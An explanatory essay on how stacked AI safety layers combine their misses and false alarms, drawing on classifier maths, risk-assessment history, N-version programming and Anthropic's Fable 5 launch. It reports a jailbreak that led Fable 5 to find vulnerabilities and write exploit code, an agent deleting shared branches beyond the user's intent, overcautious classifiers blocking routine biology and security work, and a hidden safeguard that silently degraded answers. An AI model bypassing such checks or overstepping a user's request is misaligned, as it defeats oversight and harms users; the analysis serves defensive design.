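# Dividing caution among stacked safety layers in AI systems

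## Safety layers and the two kinds of error

A safety layer is a single mechanism that can stop, change or flag what an AI system does, such as a program that screens incoming requests or a person who approves an action before it runs. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually run several layers at once. The layers and the rule that combines their verdicts make up the system's stack. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that the major AI laboratories have increasingly converged on such stacks, an approach that security engineers call defence in depth. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives the usual reason in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its most capable models: no layer is a perfect defence alone, but together they make a model very difficult to misuse.

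Every safety layer makes mistakes, and whoever tunes it has to choose which kind to prefer. It is natural to make that choice separately for each layer and to lean towards caution every time. But users interact with the whole stack, and the combined effect of these cautious choices is less obvious.

### A request on its way through the stack

Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot why a bacterial culture keeps dying is a student or works in a laboratory, but a very few may intend harm.

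The request first reaches an input filter, a separate classifier that reads the prompt and can block it before the main model starts answering. The filter must judge the request from its text alone, without seeing the answer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that such filters also decode common text encodings and read the earlier conversation, because a harmful purpose may emerge only over several turns.

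The next layer is the model itself, which developers train to decline certain requests. It makes both kinds of error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports biology results for the model's own responses, not counting the separate monitors. The flagship version, Sol, answered unsafely on 5.7% of the most severe test prompts and wrongly refused 1.1% of the benign ones.

While a model works on its answer, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that carry its intermediate results. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts the added computation for one mid-sized open model at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token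 (a word or piece of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In GPT-5.6 Sol, a suspicious pattern in the activations pauses the answer on the user's screen while a second check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

An output filter then checks the answer. Some answers look harmless without the question that prompted them, so Cunningham and colleagues moved to what they call an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and answer together while the model is still writing the answer.

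Human review is the last layer. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a set level of risk may go to deeper automated review and in certain cases to a person, who can look for a pattern across many conversations. The company can then restrict or ban the account. It cannot take back an answer the user has already read, so this layer does more to limit repeated misuse than to stop any single request. Anthropic similarly surrounds its classifiers with access controls and offline monitoring.

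### An action at a permission check

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or fetching web pages. With an agent, the thing to judge is an action, and the layers sit in different places. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists filters on what the agent reads, verification of its plans, and permission gates and sandboxes (sealed-off environments) around its actions.

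Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such gate in detail. In one incident, a user told Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project), and it started deleting branches on the shared server. In auto mode, that command would go through several checks. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, any rules the user has set to forbid an action or require a prompt before it apply first. Auto mode then allows a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control. Deleting a branch on a server fits neither exemption, so the command goes to a classifier.

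That classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic strips out the agent's commentary so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the verdict. It also strips out tool results, because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. In the branch case, the classifier would block the command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent gets the reason for the denial and can try something safer. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a human.

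Before auto mode, the main safety layer was human review, which was weak. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. People protecting their own files might be more careful than paid testers working on an artificial project, but Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, which gives little sign that they read the prompts closely.

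### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A safety layer can miss a harmful request or action, or raise a false alarm on a harmless one. The miss rate *m* is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of harmless cases it flags, so neither rate depends on how common harmful cases are.

Most automated layers compute a score and flag whatever scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of the same width that overlap a little, with harmful requests scoring higher on average. Suppose also that the layer misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 2% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold until misses halve to 5% raises false alarms to 4.5%, and lowering it until misses fall to 1% raises them to 15.6%. Only a classifier that separates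 the two groups better can reduce both rates at once.

The permission classifier in Claude Code makes a similar trade through its instructions instead of a numerical threshold. Its first stage is a quick check, instructed to err towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it raised false alarms at a rate of 8.5%, and on a set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 6.6%. A second stage then reasons at length about the actions the first stage flagged. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The exact miss rates deserve little weight because 52 cases is a small sample, but a rise would be expected because the second stage can only clear actions that the first stage flagged.

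When a layer scores an answer while the model is still writing it, a long answer creates many chances for a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts one whenever a safe answer's score crosses the threshold at any step. Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single spike doesn't get the whole answer flagged.

Developers set thresholds in different ways. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms. In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues instead fix the rate of false alarms by setting the classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measure how many attacks get past it. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a band it calls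 a safety margin, in order to miss fewer harmful ones. It has since changed the same model's biology classifier to trigger on far fewer benign requests. In each case the developer adjusted a classifier, and the model's trained refusals add to what that classifier blocks.

### Independent layers under a veto rule

The simplest way to combine layers is a veto rule, under which a request goes ahead only if every layer allows it. If the layers err independently, two short calculations give the stack's two error rates. Errors are independent if, among harmful requests, a miss by one layer doesn't change the probability of a miss by another, and the same holds for false alarms among harmless requests.

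A harmful request gets through the stack only if every layer misses it, which is a joint miss. With independent layers the probabilities multiply:

joint miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

A harmless request gets through only if no layer flags it. Each layer passes it with probability 1 − *f*, so all of them pass it with the product of those terms, and the stack flags it in the remaining cases:

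false-alarm rate of the stack = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ)

If three independent layers each miss 10% and falsely flag 2%, their miss rates multiply, so all three miss together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the time. The combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, which is close to the 6% obtained by adding the three rates. Adding gives a close approximation whenever the rates are small.

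This is a strong argument for stacking. In the bell-curve example, a single layer would have to flag about 40% of harmless requests to cut its misses to 0.1%, while three layers achieve the same miss rate by flagging 5.9% together. But the argument depends heavily on the layers missing requests independently. If all three miss exactly the same requests, their joint miss rate stays at 10%.

### When harm is rare

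An operator can't tell from error rates alone how many people a stack will turn away, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. For example, 100 in a million requests might be harmful. This proportion is plausible, given OpenAI's estimate that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy, although that figure counts the model's answers, not users' requests.

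| Layers in the stack | Harmful requests stopped, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged, of 999,900 | Extra harmless requests flagged for each extra harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 20,000 | 220 |
| 2 | 99 | 39,600 | 2,200 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 58,800 | 21,300 |

The full stack stops almost all of the 100 harmful requests, but it also stops about 58,800 harmless ones, so only one flagged request in 590 is harmful. The last column matters most when deciding whether to add a layer. Each new layer adds roughly the same number of false alarms but has only a tenth as many harmful requests left to catch, so the number of new false alarms per harmful request caught rises about tenfold.

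Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure here. The three-layer stack is right 94.1% of the time, but a system with no safeguards would be right 99.99% of the time. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that when most cases are harmless, a predictor can miss much of the real risk and still have high accuracy.

Whether the third layer is worth having depends on the harm. Out of every ten million requests, it stops about nine more harmful ones and flags about 192,000 more harmless ones. Many operators would accept that to block instructions that could help someone spread a disease, but not to block crude jokes. The frequency of the harm also matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate in each category of harm by how often that category occurs in real use,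 since a 1% failure rate means far more bad answers in a common category than in a rare one.

### Where the caution should sit

An operator who has set a target, such as letting through no more than one harmful request in a thousand, still has to decide how to divide caution among the layers. Many combinations of thresholds would meet the target. All the layers could be moderately strict, or one could be very strict and the others lax. The operator could also drop the veto rule for some layers and send the cases they flag to a better check.

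Caution in separate layers may add up to more protection, because each layer's caution can stop what the previous one missed. The product formula is based on this idea. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with assumed figures. A model that refuses 60% of direct attacks lets 40% through on its own. Adding an input filter that catches 70% and an output filter that catches 50% reduces that to 6%.

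Refusals may accumulate instead. In the same example, the stack wrongly blocks 4.9% of legitimate requests. Nobody may have chosen that rate, since each team is responsible only for its own share. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written before the release of a model with much stronger hacking abilities, warns users that the extra checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

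Stacked layers can also leave a gap if none of the cautious ones is in a position to catch a given danger. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes the case of a user who gets an assistant to fetch documents that the user has no right to read. The wording of the request doesn't reveal this, so in the example the model and both filters let every attempt through, and only access control on the documents reduces the success rate, to 2%. A gap can also come from the way the layers connect. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) at first used a classifier to decide which prompts should receive extra protection, to spare ordinary users its drawbacks. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful prompts, which then went to the model with no defence. The team removed the classifier and applied the protection to every request,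 including harmless ones.

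## What a safety margin is and when margins add up

A safety margin is the range of probably safe cases that a layer blocks anyway to allow for its own errors. Whether the margins of several layers add up depends on what each layer guards against. Two layers with wide margins may together block no more than one of them would alone, or far more than either team intended.

### Margin and accuracy

Suppose a layer scores requests for danger, and its operator wants to stop every request whose true danger is at least *b*, the policy line. If the scores were exact, the operator would put the threshold at *b*. But a score is the true danger plus some error, so with the threshold at *b*, a request right on the policy line would have an even chance of scoring too low and getting through. The operator therefore puts the threshold lower, at *t*. The margin consists of the requests that score between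 *t* and *b*, and its width is *b* − *t*.

How much protection a given width buys depends on the size of the errors. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ (roughly, the size of a typical error), a request on the policy line gets through with probability

Φ(−(*b* − *t*) / σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With no margin this is 50%. A margin of one σ brings it down to 16%, a margin of 1.64σ to 5%, and a margin of 2.33σ to 1%. Requests well above the policy line get through less often.

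Only the ratio of margin to error matters in this formula, so an operator can reduce misses by widening the margin or by improving the classifier, which makes σ smaller. Widening the margin moves the threshold, and every harmless request between the old threshold and the new one becomes a false alarm. If σ halves, the operator can halve the margin and keep the same protection. Many of the false alarms in a margin come from the operator's choice of threshold rather than from classifier error. The classifier may have correctly scored a request as probably harmless, and the operator chose to block it anyway.

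A user can't easily tell whether a developer has raised the threshold or improved the classifier. In the earlier bell-curve example, a layer that missed 1% of harmful requests flagged 15.6% of harmless ones. Suppose an update cuts those false alarms by 85%, to 2.3%. If the developer only raised the threshold, misses rise from 1% to 8.9%. If misses stayed at 1%, the new classifier must separate the two groups better, with the centres of the bell curves about 29% further apart. Users would see the same drop in false alarms in both cases, so they would need the miss rates from before and after the update to tell which had happened.

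A developer can also move the policy line by deciding to allow a kind of request it previously prohibited. The layer then blocks less, even though the classifier and the width of the margin stay the same.

### Three ways margins combine

The simplest case is several layers that limit the same quantity. Suppose a company lets an agent make purchases but wants none above $1,000. The agent's instructions set a limit of $900, the payment tool $800, and the finance department's monitor $950. Under a veto rule the strictest limit governs, so nothing above $800 goes through. The separate margins are $100, $200 and $50, and the stack's margin is the largest of these, $200, not their sum, $350. The two looser limits block nothing extra while the payment tool works, but they would still apply if it failed.

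This is exact only if every layer uses the same price. Suppose instead that the final price depends on shipping and exchange rates, and each of the three layers makes its own estimate, with an independent error whose standard deviation is $20. If all three have a limit of $800, a purchase that really costs $780 has a 16% chance of being blocked by each layer and a 40% chance of being blocked by at least one of them.

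Margins add or multiply when a layer pads an estimate that an earlier layer has already padded. Before running a database command, an agent estimates that it will delete 100 records and, to be safe, reports 200. A permission check doubles the number it receives. A monitor doubles it again, to 800, and blocks the command because its limit is 500. Measured against the agent's best estimate, the real limit is 500 ÷ 8, or about 62 records. If each step had added 100 records instead of doubling, the final estimate would have been 400 and the real limit would have been 200. Nobody chose either of these real limits, and the designers could avoid the problem by having each layer pass on its best estimate and the uncertainty, then padding once at the end.

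If the layers judge different quantities, each blocks its own region, and under a veto rule the stack blocks any request that falls in at least one of them. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmless requests, 30 fall in a biology filter's margin, 40 in a cybersecurity filter's and 20 in a privacy filter's. With no overlap, the stack blocks 90. If the two smaller margins lie entirely inside the largest, it blocks 40. If the margins overlap only by chance, it blocks about 87. No filter's margin widens another's, but someone whose work touches all three fields has to stay clear of all three margins. Control engineers add similar margins to the limits on a machine's state, and the blocked regions together can leave no permitted action.

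Most layers in a chatbot's stack pass on a verdict rather than an estimate, which limits repeated padding between layers. Padding can still accumulate while a single layer is being developed. A policy team may define a forbidden category more broadly than the harm it has in mind. Labelers may then mark doubtful training examples as forbidden, and an engineer may set a low flagging threshold for the classifier trained on those labels.

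### Compounded conservatism

Risk analysts have argued for decades about repeated padding, which they call compounded conservatism. Their standard example is the health risk from a pollutant. An assessor estimates this risk by multiplying factors such as the pollutant's concentration in the water, how much water people drink, for how many years, and how potent the pollutant is. Each factor is uncertain or varies between people, so a cautious assessor picks a high value for each one.

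Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser criticized this practice in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). They objected that the cautious assumptions multiply into an estimate far above the likely risk, and that the overstatement is largest for the least understood hazards. A regulator who ranks hazards by such estimates may restrict a little-known chemical that probably does slight harm and neglect a familiar one that does more, so caution in the estimates can reduce overall safety. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted assessors to report the expected risk and let the officials making the decision choose how cautious to be.

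The size of the effect is easy to work out when each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Multiplying the factors is the same as adding their logarithms. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its middle. Take three independent factors whose logarithms all have standard deviation σ. Multiplying their 95th percentiles gives a point 3 × 1.645σ above the middle of the product's curve. But the standard deviation of that curve is only √3 × σ, because a high value of one factor often coincides with a low value of another. The point therefore lies

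3 × 1.645σ / (√3 × σ) = √3 × 1.645 = 2.85

standard deviations up, which is about the 99.8th percentile of the product. With five factors it lies √5 × 1.645 = 3.68 standard deviations up, at about the 99.99th. The assessor allowed a one-in-twenty chance of a higher value at each step and ended with a chance of about one in 450 for three factors, or one in 8,500 for five.

The table adds the sizes involved, for factors whose 95th percentile is three times their median.

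| Factors | Percentile reached by multiplying 95th percentiles | That product, as a multiple of the median | True 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Percentile to use for each factor to land on the true 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 3 | 3 | 95th |
| 2 | 99th | 9 | 4.7 | 88th |
| 3 | 99.8th | 27 | 6.7 | 83rd |
| 5 | 99.99th | 243 | 11.7 | 77th |

With five factors, the cautious estimate is about 21 times the true 95th percentile of the risk. To get the true 95th percentile, an assessor would have to use roughly the 77th percentile for each factor, which would look careless to anyone checking the factors separately.

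Compounding is severe when factors are independent and have equal spread. If one factor's logarithm has five times the spread of each of the other two, multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives only the 98.7th percentile of the product. If all the factors rise and fall together, it gives exactly the 95th, with no compounding. The effect therefore has to be measured in each application. David Burmaster and Robert Harris did this for the US programme for cleaning up contaminated land in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments* (1993). They compared the official method's single estimate with a full distribution of the risk and found that the estimate lay well above the 95th percentile. In *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1994), Alison Cullen examined how to express such results. The choice of measure matters because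 the same increase can seem small as a step from the 99.8th percentile to the 99.99th but large as a step from 27 times the median to 243 times.

Defenders of conservative defaults point out that underestimating a risk may lead to deaths, while overestimating it usually costs money. They add that formal assessments leave out things such as unusually sensitive people and hazards that nobody has tested for, and that the padding makes up for these omissions. Adam Finkel argued along these lines in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989). Another argument is that a cautious default gives a chemical's manufacturer, who is best placed to study it, a reason to produce the data that would replace the default.

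The point about omissions applies strongly to AI safeguards, because attackers keep finding requests that the developer didn't think of. The practical argument is weaker for AI, because the developer that sets a cautious default must also produce the better evidence, and the pressure to do so comes mainly from frustrated customers. But even a strong case for caution is a reason to choose a high total margin, not to let the total result from several separate choices that nobody has multiplied together.

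### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with deliberately wide safety margins. A small group of vetted organisations received the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said it accepted overly broad safeguards so that it could release Fable 5 quickly as well as safely. When one of the new classifiers fires, a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which is less disruptive for the user than a refusal. The *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, states that Anthropic put robustness and coverage first and left precision until after the launch.

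In cybersecurity the margin has a fairly clear position. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or testing a client's defences by attacking them. Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic aims to block it until it can better control who has access.
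- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding flaws that other models can already find.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging and installing security patches.

The policy line separates high-risk from low-risk dual use. Anthropic expects to let many low-risk requests through, but it blocks a large fraction of them, along with some benign requests, as a safety margin to miss fewer high-risk requests. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model by lowering the threshold for blocking without moving the policy line, knowing that this would cause more false alarms.

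The biology margin was even broader. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. It worried about well-resourced attackers, and its tests showed that the new model could do real laboratory science. In one test, the model outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy depends on this skill, which could also help someone design a dangerous virus. So Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

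This margin came more from the choice of category than from a threshold. A classifier can recognise biology very well and still be unable to tell a student from a weapons programme. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (Understanding AI) reports that the question "What is protein?", put to Fable 5 the day after the launch, was downgraded to the weaker model. By the time the article came out, the question got a normal answer.

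On average, the safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is a reasonable measure of the burden on users overall, but a poor measure of how wide the margin was in any one field. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and every one of them triggered a classifier, biologists would have found the model useless for their work, but the overall rate could still have been below 5%.

### The dispute over invisible safeguards

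One safeguard at the launch was meant to be much narrower. When users asked for help developing frontier language models, the most capable ones, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and users would get no notice. The original system card, which thezvi reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, mentioned changing the user's prompt, steering the model's activations or slightly adjusting its parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

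AI researchers objected strongly, above all to the secrecy. Critics feared that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably, and some said they couldn't trust a model that might get worse without notice. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a different complaint from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai. He argued that if the aim was to slow the race towards self-improving AI, the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it.

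Anthropic backed down the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. The company said an invisible safeguard could have a narrower target, which let it ship quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice the wrong tradeoff and apologised.

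The explanation is plausible, since someone who sees every block can reword a request until it gets through, and so learn where the threshold is. A visible layer therefore needs a margin against such probing as well as against its own errors. But secrecy also hides false alarms. A researcher who gets a poor answer has no reason to report a wrongful block, so the developer loses a source of corrections, and nobody outside can check a claim that errors are rare. Later evidence also casts some doubt on how much precision depended on secrecy. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* reports that the visible safeguard for frontier model development had one of the lowest false-positive rates by September 2026, although the company had by then had three months to refine it.

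Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. Anthropic would have to move the policy line to do that, because no improvement in the classifier would be enough.

### Suspension and return

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Their prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

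Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. By the company's account, the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin, where the classifiers were blocking routine defensive work as a precaution. A wide margin is also useful because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the threshold allows requests that are unlikely to do harm. But outsiders can't easily tell a breach of the margin from a more serious one. In this case, a breach that Anthropic considered minor led to the model being unavailable for nearly three weeks.

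Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. So for most users, the retraining widened the safety margin around behaviour that Anthropic itself regarded as low-risk.

### Looser settings and a better classifier

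In July Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model with looser settings. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic predicts that the model's cybersecurity classifiers will intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. They let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code but block exploit generation, penetration testing and the scanning of compiled programs for flaws. The settings are looser because Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but far behind it at turning them into working attacks, so a request the classifiers miss is likely to do less damage. The Opus 5 system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*, describes the model's cybersecurity safeguards as resembling Fable 5's. These statements suggest that most of the reduction came from a looser policy rather than a more accurate classifier.

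Anthropic has also adjusted settings in the other direction. Opus 5 has biology safeguards similar to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is more capable in biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers like Fable 5's, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

The August update to Fable 5's own biology safeguards is harder to interpret. Over several weeks, Anthropic consulted internal and external experts and rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing benign uses in detail. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, a separate figure from the 85% for Opus 5. Fable 5 now answers far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design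 still go to a weaker model, which has been Opus 5 since July.

Anthropic's diagram of the update shows the boundary moving towards the harmful end, and the company credits a classifier that better distinguishes benign requests from dual-use ones. This is credible because the new training data it describes included distinctions that the launch version largely did not make. But Anthropic published no miss rate for either version. It reported only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. In the bell-curve example, an 85% cut in false alarms could come with an unchanged miss rate or one nearly nine times as high.

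The true increase in misses is probably nearer the low end. The launch margin was so broad that much of it can't have contained many dangerous requests, and even a mediocre classifier can recognise that a question about what protein is is harmless. The improvement for harmless users may also be greater than 85%, because that figure covers all fallbacks, including the ones Anthropic still wants. If 10 of every 100 fallbacks at launch were on dual-use requests and those 10 remain, a fall to 15 fallbacks reduces false alarms from 90 to 5, or by 94%.

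Customers had been pressing for such changes. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models says its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The article reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, had 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, which is probably the August improvement again, and roughly 60% fewer per session in cybersecurity for some users. Without miss rates, we can't tell how much of the cybersecurity reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a higher threshold. Anthropic still describes its Fable safeguards as intentionally broad and tells people who do routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates, even with the newer Fable 5.2.

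## Whether layers miss the same dangers

Widening one layer's safety margin helps only against harmful requests that the other layers would have let through. If the layers tend to miss the same requests, each layer's extra caution mostly catches requests that another layer already catches. The product formula for the joint miss rate ignores this because it assumes independent misses, but for two layers, adding one more number is enough to correct it.

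### The correlation between two layers' misses

Take a set of harmful requests and write 1 next to each one that a layer misses and 0 next to each one it catches. Doing this for two layers gives two columns of ones and zeros, and φ (phi) is the ordinary correlation coefficient between them. It is 0 if the misses are independent, positive if the layers miss the same requests more often than chance would produce, and negative if they do so less often. With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂,

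joint miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + φ × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The first term is the product from the independent case, and the second corrects it. The equation is exact for any two layers because it only rearranges the definition of φ.

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and φ is 0.43. The joint miss rate is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.43 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.0387 = 4.9%

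instead of the 1% that independence would give. The second layer still helps, but it cuts misses by about half, not by nine tenths. When the first layer misses a request, the second one misses it too 49% of the time.

A layer can add no protection even when φ is small. Two layers can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone, so φ can reach 1 only if their miss rates are equal. If one layer misses 1% and the other 20%, the highest possible φ is 0.20. At that value the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection. It therefore makes sense to compare φ with its maximum for the two miss rates.

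With three layers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all the layers miss the same danger. If each layer misses 10% of dangers and φ is 0.43 for every pair, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from 0% to 4.9%. An operator has to measure the whole stack to find the actual rate.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without communicating, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. Engineers hoped that the separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

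Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate development does not guarantee this. In their model, every input *x* has a difficulty θ(*x*), the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on it. For any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

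joint failure rate = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is how often both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, so they fail together at least that often, and more often if some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

The same reasoning applies to safety layers. Suppose one harmful request in ten is hard to recognise, perhaps because its purpose is well disguised. Each layer misses 69% of the hard requests and 3.4% of the others, or about 10% overall. Two such layers jointly miss 0.1 × 0.69² + 0.9 × 0.034², or 4.9%, as in the example with φ at 0.43. The layers don't influence each other and need not share any code. Their misses are correlated only because some requests are harder to recognise than others.

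Eckhardt and Lee calculated how much this could matter for programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs. They assumed that about 99% of inputs cause no trouble and that up to a tenth of all programs fail on a very few inputs. An engineer would then need seventeen versions to get the majority's failure rate below one in a billion, while the independence formula predicts five.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. If two layers each have a hard tenth of requests, as before, but the two tenths don't overlap, both layers miss 2 × 0.1 × 0.69 × 0.034 + 0.8 × 0.034², or about 0.6%, which is lower than if their misses were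 independent.

This is the theoretical case for building a stack from different kinds of layers, but its practical strength is less clear. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report one experiment with a negative correlation between methods, but they call it rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming such a result in a real system. They also point out that a different method may be a worse one, so two programs built with the best available method can fail together less often than a good program and a poor one built differently.

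### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

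The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of cases. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from Irvine failed on all of those cases too, although independence predicts less than one shared failure for that pair.

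Some of the shared errors that Knight and Leveson found were easy to understand in hindsight. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Anyone could plausibly have made these mistakes, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all involved programs from both universities.

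The experiment used one small task, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Proponents of N-version programming criticized it, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Redundancy still helped in the experiment. Littlewood and colleagues note that a majority vote of three of these programs was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, although some single programs were more reliable than some groups of three.

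AI layers may have more in common than those students did. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what two AI components can share, including training data, an underlying model, safety training and the software around them. Buying from two companies removes only some of this overlap, because both train on much the same public text. Ghanem cites two 2026 repetitions of the Knight and Leveson experiment that used AI coding agents as the programmers and again found many shared failures. He also cites evidence that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

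### Common-cause failures

In the difficulty model, some requests are harder than others for every layer. Reliability engineers often use a simpler picture, called a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several components together. In a factory, the cause might be vibration or a badly calibrated instrument. In a stack of safety layers, it might be a shared step that garbles text in some languages before it reaches any filter. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such events can undo the benefit of redundancy, and they credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on modeling them.

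The simplest model is the beta factor, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains. A share β of each component's failures comes from the common cause, and the remaining 1 − β strikes that component alone. For *n* layers that each miss a small share *m*,

joint miss rate ≈ β*m* + ((1 − β)*m*)ⁿ

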